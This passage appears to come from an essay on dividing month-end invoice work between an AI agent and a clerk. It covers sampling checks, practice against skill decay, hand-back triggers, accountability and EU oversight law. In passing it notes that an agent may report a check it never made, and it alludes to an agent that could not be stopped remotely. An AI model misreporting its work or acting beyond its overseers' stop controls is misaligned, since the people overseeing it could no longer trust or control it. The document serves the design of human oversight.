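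What people do during the manual period matters as much as its length. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study sometimes flew with the autopilot off while following the steering display, but only two also turned the display off. With the display on, software still calculates where to steer, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this kind of practice is enough. A clerk who follows the agent's list of records to check gets the same limited practice, and would have to choose which records to check in order to keep the skill.

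### Simulated failures

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to wait for, so pilots and reactor operators practise handling them in simulators. Such practice can work well. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did.

But a simulator can include only failures that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The pilots' results support her concern. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in training, yet they did no better than the others when instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. With so few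 pilots, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from this practice.

An accounts department can build a cheap simulator from old cases. A colleague picks mismatches whose cause the company later confirmed and removes the explanation. The cases should vary, because a clerk who has practised on five late deliveries may assume the next mismatch is one too. The colleague could also withhold the agent's log, or include a delivery note with a wrong date so the clerk has to notice an unreliable source.

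### Attempting the task first

The clerk can also practice on current work by working out an explanation before reading the agent's. The sampled deep checks already work this way, to avoid what Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring bias. Doing this for more cases should also help preserve skill.

There is indirect evidence that experts maintain their skills by trying a task before reading the agent's answer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had to solve problems themselves learned more than people with an assistant, and those who asked the assistant only about concepts did better than those who handed over the coding. These results don't show that trying first would make an expert better at the work a year later. This is reasonable to test because doing so needs no simulator.

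If the clerk fully investigates every mismatch before reading the agent's explanation, the company saves no time by using the agent. A short attempt may be a good compromise. The clerk could spend two minutes writing down the most likely cause and the record that would confirm it. This exercises the judgement that fades without practice and leaves the searching to the agent.

### How often to practise

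No study establishes a practice schedule for office work. The available evidence suggests practising skills that involve judgement at least every three months. People lost cognitive flying skills after four months without flying, and the rules for airline pilots and reactor operators both use a cycle of about three months.

Suppose training raised a clerk's success rate at explaining mismatches from 40 to 90 percent. If the clerk then loses half of that gain at a steady rate over 6.5 months, as the meta-analysis found for accuracy, the success rate falls to about 78 percent after three months and 65 percent after 6.5 months.

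Even occasional practice seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, people who had a few chances to perform a task during the gap lost accuracy more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month (the average loss was 0.08). There was no such benefit for speed. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the effect.

New staff probably need practice more often than experienced staff. A MITRE review (2021) describes an experiment in which rehearsal helped people retain a tracking task if they had trained for up to eight days, but made no difference if they had trained for ten. Casner and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the 1971 flying study, but only for hand-eye skills. Cognitive skills needed regular practice however well people had first learned them.

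A company can adjust the schedule by measuring the clerk's unaided work. If the clerk already investigates five random mismatches from scratch each month to check on the agent, those 15 cases a quarter serve as both practice and a test. Once the suppliers have confirmed what happened, the company can count how many the clerk got right. A clerk who is still 90 percent accurate has about a 6 percent chance of getting four or more of the 15 wrong, compared with about 83 percent for a clerk whose accuracy has fallen to 65 percent. A cutoff of four errors would miss a fall to 80 percent about two times in three, so a company that needs to detect smaller losses has to combine several quarters or use more old cases.

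## A delegation plan for one workplace, and how far the research transfers

The accounts department can now decide who does each subtask of the month-end invoices, how to check it and what would change the arrangement. In the two tables below, an asterisk marks an entry that experiments support. The other entries are judgements.

| Subtask | Who does it at first | Check | Hand-back trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
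| Collect documents | Agent | A program counts documents against orders | A document is still missing after two searches |
| Match lines | Agent | The clerk repeats 20 comparisons each afternoon, and ten more after a new layout or price list | Three errors in the 20 |
| Investigate mismatches | Agent if the files hold the facts, otherwise the clerk | The clerk compares each explanation with the documents | A fact is missing, or 25 explanations are waiting |
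| Decide disputed amounts | Clerk* | A manager reviews large amounts | None, because the agent never has this subtask |
| Post entries | Agent, once the clerk approves the list | A program compares the accounts with the list | Two failed comparisons |
| Write to suppliers | Clerk; the agent drafts when more than 24 letters are waiting | The clerk reads and sends every letter | Fewer than 16 letters are waiting |

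| Subtask | Who may switch | Hand-back note | Done by hand | Give the agent more if | Give it less if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Software for one case, clerk for all | What is missing and where the agent looked | Cases handed back | It misses nothing in 300 orders: it may ask the warehouse for copies | A gap leads to a needless letter |
| Match lines | Clerk | Every line compared since the last good sample | One morning a month* | Under 2% are wrong over a quarter: sample every second day | Over 8% are wrong in a month |
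| Investigate mismatches | Software may pause it, clerk may take any case | Decision needed, deadline, work done, assumptions, failed attempts* | Five a month from scratch*, plus cases that need a phone call | An audit shows that the time saved outweighs the extra errors | The clerk finds six or fewer of ten planted errors |
| Decide disputed amounts | Finance manager only | None | All | Its proposals match the clerk's on a year of differences under £5: it may accept these | A supplier keeps overcharging by just under £5 |
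| Post entries | Software may stop it, only the clerk may restart it | Entries posted, reversed and still waiting | One batch a quarter | No comparison fails for a year: the clerk approves only disputed entries | A wrong entry leads to a wrong payment |
| Write to suppliers | Software, under a rule the clerk sets* | Drafts, letters sent and promises made | Most letters in a normal week | The clerk corrects no facts in 50 drafts: it drafts all routine queries | A false complaint reaches a supplier |

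The agent also asks before every payment.

Only five of the 48 entries have an asterisk. The clerk keeps disputed amounts partly because, in the simulated battle, wrong advice about a decision did more harm than a plain list of facts. Software starts the drafting because students who had to press the space bar to ask for help found the work more demanding. The morning of matching and the five investigations from scratch are based on the gauge experiment, in which people noticed more failures after working manually for a while. The contents of the note are based on the hospital trial of structured handovers. All of these experiments are older than AI agents, and none took place in an accounts department.

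The sampling and practice take the clerk about 16 hours a month, if repeating one comparison takes a minute. Suppose the department has 100 mismatches a month and the agent investigates the 70 that the files fully explain, with 95 percent success. If the clerk catches 90 percent of the agent's errors and each missed error wastes 300 minutes, the payoff formula gives a saving of about 48 hours on investigations alone. On these figures, the plan saves more time than the sampling and practice take. In a department with only 20 mismatches a month, they would take more time than the investigations save, so the clerk should check and practise less.

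### A bad month

Suppose a paper supplier starts listing its paper in reams instead of boxes. An order for 100 boxes at £14 now appears on the invoice as 500 reams at £2.80. The columns look the same, so nobody notices the change. A capable agent might work it out by itself, but suppose this one reports that the supplier has billed for 400 boxes too many.

The department normally has five mismatches a day but now has 15. The extra ten seem to need only the files, so they all go to the agent, which now produces 13 or 14 explanations a day instead of three or four. The clerk has an hour a day to check them, enough for six. Without a plan, about 150 unread explanations would pile up over 20 working days, and checking them would take 25 hours.

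Under the plan, the afternoon sample should reveal the problem quickly. If the false mismatches raise the agent's error rate from 5 to 20 percent, the sample has a 79 percent chance of reaching three errors on the first day and a 96 percent chance of doing so by the second. If it doesn't, the limit of 25 waiting explanations stops new investigations on the fourth day, which keeps the backlog from growing but doesn't show what caused it.

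The clerk sees that the errors come from one supplier and takes back only that supplier's lines. The hand-back note lists every line the agent has compared since the last good sample, so the clerk can find the false mismatches and cancel the investigations they triggered. The clerk then tells the agent that a box holds five reams and checks ten new lines before returning the work to it. Ten correct lines are enough to show that this fault is fixed, because it affected every line, but they would be weak evidence that an occasional fault was fixed. A program that compared totals as well as quantities would have prevented the false mismatches, since both versions of the invoice come to £1,400.

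This month also shows a flaw in the plan. Ten false mismatches a day could soon push the number of waiting letters above 24. The software would then hand the drafting to the agent, which would write complaints about boxes that nobody had billed for. The company should suspend the backlog rule whenever an earlier subtask is in doubt.

The clerk was also lucky that the queue grew, because a different change could have hidden mismatches. If a new layout led the agent to read the quantity delivered instead of the quantity billed, an invoice for 20 boxes too many would appear to match. The queue would shrink and the company would overpay. Only the daily sample would be likely to catch this, which is a reason to keep sampling even when everything looks fine. Sampling also produces about three false alarms every two months, so the clerk should look at the errors before taking back the whole subtask.

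### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

The case for using the older research is that its main findings are about people. Clerks, like pilots, have limited attention and forget what they don't practise. Complacency has appeared among experienced pilots, students watching gauges and developers approving an agent's actions, so it doesn't seem to depend on the equipment. It may not even be limited to humans, since the AI reviewer of financial briefs also looked up fewer figures when told that errors were rare.

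The software in the gauge experiments was simpler than an AI agent. It had one job and could fail in only one way, by missing a fault, and people could see the pointer for themselves. An agent that investigates a mismatch can fail in ways nobody has listed, and the clerk may see only the documents it cites. It may also report a check it never made. People may therefore miss more of an agent's failures than the gauge experiments suggest. But an agent can also mark an answer as uncertain or point to the page that supports it, which the gauge software could not do, so people could instead miss fewer.

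Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice without making their joint decisions more accurate. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) write in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that neither explanations nor confidence scores have reliably improved joint performance. So a clerk who reads a fluent account of the missing boxes still has to check the delivery note.

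Agents also change more often than aircraft. A pilot may fly the same type for years and learn how it behaves, but a new model can replace the one behind an agent within months, making the clerk's sense of where it goes wrong out of date. In the gauge experiments, people stayed alert when the software's reliability kept changing, but they could see its misses within seconds, whereas a clerk may not learn of an error for three weeks. The company should therefore run last year's invoices through each new model before using it, and return to the starting arrangement if the results differ much.

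Most of the older experiments paired one person with one machine, while an office may run many agents at once. One person can supervise only so many agents, and the agents may also delegate to one another. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third. If each carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the last agent without anyone questioning it. Cockpit research offers little guidance on such chains.

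Many of the participants were students who spent an hour or two in a simulator. In the Navy's research, experienced pilots also noticed fewer faults once software monitored the gauges, but the decline was much smaller. An accounts department can reasonably expect its clerk to become less watchful, but it has to plant errors and count how many the clerk misses to find out by how much.

### When the AI does better alone

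Partial delegation assumes that a person adds something. If an AI is better than the person at a task, keeping the person involved may make the results worse. The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that this often happened.

A study of medical diagnosis that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 makes the objection hard to dismiss. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the method. Whoever is making the diagnosis gets a short case summary that doesn't give away the answer, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time before committing to a diagnosis. A language model acts as gatekeeper and reveals results only on request. A separate judge scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, works through each case with a simulated panel of experts (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can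 diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

| Correct diagnoses | 304 complex cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | 47% (all doctors) |
| Doctors without references | 22% | |

Suppose a doctor has the last word, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's. In 53 percent of the complex cases the AI would be right and the doctor wrong (0.83 × 0.64), and in 6 percent it would be the other way round (0.17 × 0.36). To improve on the AI, the doctor would have to be almost nine times as likely to overrule it in the second kind of case as in the first. For the emergency cases the figure is about four and a half. Assuming independence probably overstates how often the doctor would be right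 when the AI is wrong, since a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for people too.

The study has limits. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would refer a baffling case to specialists. Someone wrote up each case afterwards, so the useful findings were already in the file, and the gatekeeper invented a realistic result when anyone ordered a test the file didn't contain. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of these diagnoses, so the study didn't measure health outcomes. The published scores compare the AI alone with doctors alone, so they don't show how well a doctor using the AI would do.

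Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Doctors will assess the same patients independently, so this study too will test the AI and doctors separately. Using real patients will address the complaint about simulated cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) already reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency cases from that hospital.

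Three replies to the objection are better than hoping that these results won't hold up, but each supports less human involvement than people usually want it to.

Someone has to be accountable to the supplier, the auditor or the patient, and an agent can't be. But a manager can be accountable for a rule without taking part in every case it covers. If the company lets the agent accept invoice differences under £5, the finance manager is accountable for that limit and doesn't need to see each invoice.

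Rare failures are a stronger reason to keep people involved. A clerk who misreads reams as boxes will probably do it once, but an agent may do it on every invoice that week. Even an agent with a high average score can fail after a change that the average didn't cover. Drawing on earlier work by Raisch and Krakowski, Weiss argues that a company can automate a task once people understand it well, but that the automated version fails when conditions change, and people then have to work closely with the AI again. They can do this only if they have kept their skill. Because people are poor at spotting rare failures, this risk justifies checking samples, running independent tests and keeping people in practice, but not having the clerk second-guess every line.

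People also have an interest in the work itself. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which young professionals felt that ChatGPT took away their sense of accomplishment, and people who published text written by AI felt less ownership of it. How much this should count depends on who is affected by the lower quality. It is a good reason to let a clerk keep making phone calls to suppliers, even if that takes a few more minutes, but it doesn't justify giving a patient a less accurate diagnosis.

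Tang and colleagues suggest that the losses arise partly because people usually have to coordinate and validate everything, even when the AI is better at it. The invoice plan avoids some of this. The clerk checks a sample of the line matching but doesn't approve each line, and should overrule the agent only by pointing to a document, which ought to make correct answers much harder to overrule than wrong ones. Disputed amounts stay with the clerk as a matter of authority, regardless of who is more skilled. If an audit shows that the agent also explains mismatches better than the clerk, including those that depend on phone calls, the clerk should stop reviewing most of them.

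### Comparison with a general framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, covers delegation among any mix of people and agents, including strangers who find each other through an online market. Tomašev and colleagues present it as a proposal and report no experiment that tests it. They list 11 characteristics of a task, three of which (verifiability, reversibility and contextuality) closely match properties in the invoice ratings. They also note that the more context an agent needs, the more private information it sees, which the ratings leave out. A shared log of phone calls would help the agent explain mismatches, but it would also contain whatever suppliers said in confidence.

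The framework's main safety rule is "contract-first decomposition". Nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result, and a task that is too subjective or demanding to verify gets split into smaller ones. This works well for investigating a mismatch, where finding the delivery note is easy to verify even if choosing the explanation isn't. It works badly for disputed amounts, because however finely the clerk divides the question of whether to pay £280 to keep a supplier happy, one piece will still be a judgement that can't be tested. The plan gives that piece to a person, which the framework allows.

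Comparing triggers is more useful to the accounts department because it reveals gaps in the plan. Tomašev and colleagues include three triggers that the plan lacks: an agent that stops responding, a task that someone cancels or changes midway, and a security alert that requires immediate termination. If the agent froze at four o'clock with 14 entries posted, the clerk would get no alert. A time limit would fix this, and a rule that cancelling an order also cancels any investigation into it would cover cancelled tasks.

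One clerk and one agent have no use for much of the rest, such as competitive bids or automatic penalties for breach of contract. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results can skip most of the procedure, because the overhead would exceed the task's value. Their idea that contract terms should protect whoever receives the work, as well as whoever delegates it, does suit a small office. In the invoice job, the clerk receives work whenever the agent hands something back, so a limit on how many non-urgent cases can come back in one afternoon would protect the clerk from a backlog at half past four.

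### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. As appropriate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
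- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds a duty for organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*, these systems include tools for recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, machinery and lifts.

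Annex III doesn't list matching suppliers' invoices, so Article 14 almost certainly won't cover the agent in this plan. The software that divides the work is less clearly exempt, because Annex III includes AI systems that allocate tasks based on a worker's individual behaviour, or that monitor and evaluate a worker's performance. If the company used AI to score the clerk on planted errors and changed the clerk's duties based on the score, it could be operating a high-risk system. A fixed rule about 24 waiting letters is much safer legally because it depends on the workload rather than the clerk's behaviour or performance.

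The requirements listed in Article 14 also differ greatly in value. One is awareness of overreliance, but the 2010 review of complacency gives little reason to think that instructions alone will help. The ability to override or stop the system is more useful, provided the person has the time and information to use it.

### Responsibility and the power to intervene

Zheng and colleagues, writing about scientific work, say a person's approval is real only if that person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise the approval is only a formality, and the person may take the blame for something they could not control. They also point out that whoever selects the evidence can shape a decision without the formal right to make it. The clerk should therefore be able to open all the documents on a case,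 including those the agent left out.

Suppose a manager tells the clerk to sign off 60 explanations in an hour, or one a minute. In the checking model used earlier, a one-minute check catches only about 21 percent of errors. If 12 of the 60 explanations are wrong, even a conscientious clerk will miss nine or ten of them. Blaming the clerk for these is unfair, because the manager decided how many errors would get through by setting the deadline.

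Reprimanding the clerk also doesn't work. Blame improves results only if the person blamed could have acted differently, and a reprimand doesn't give the clerk more than an hour. A frightened clerk may start rejecting good explanations to be safe, which wastes the agent's work. Meanwhile, the manager has no reason to change the deadline, so the same thing will happen next month.

The company can avoid this by naming, for each kind of mistake, the person who has the power to prevent it.

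| Mistake | Who answers for it | Power that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk passes an explanation that the documents contradict | Clerk | Ten minutes per case and the right to refuse |
| The agent misreads a new layout and the sample is too small to show it | Finance manager | Authority to enlarge the sample |
| Software holds a genuine payment and the supplier complains | Whoever approved the rule | Authority to change the rule |
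| A new model makes more errors than the old one | Whoever approved the update | A test on old invoices, and the option to refuse or delay the update |

The clerk is responsible for only one of these. For that to be fair, the clerk also needs a way to stop the agent remotely, including from a phone. Summer Yue didn't have one. The company should test that its stop control works before the agent posts its first entry.
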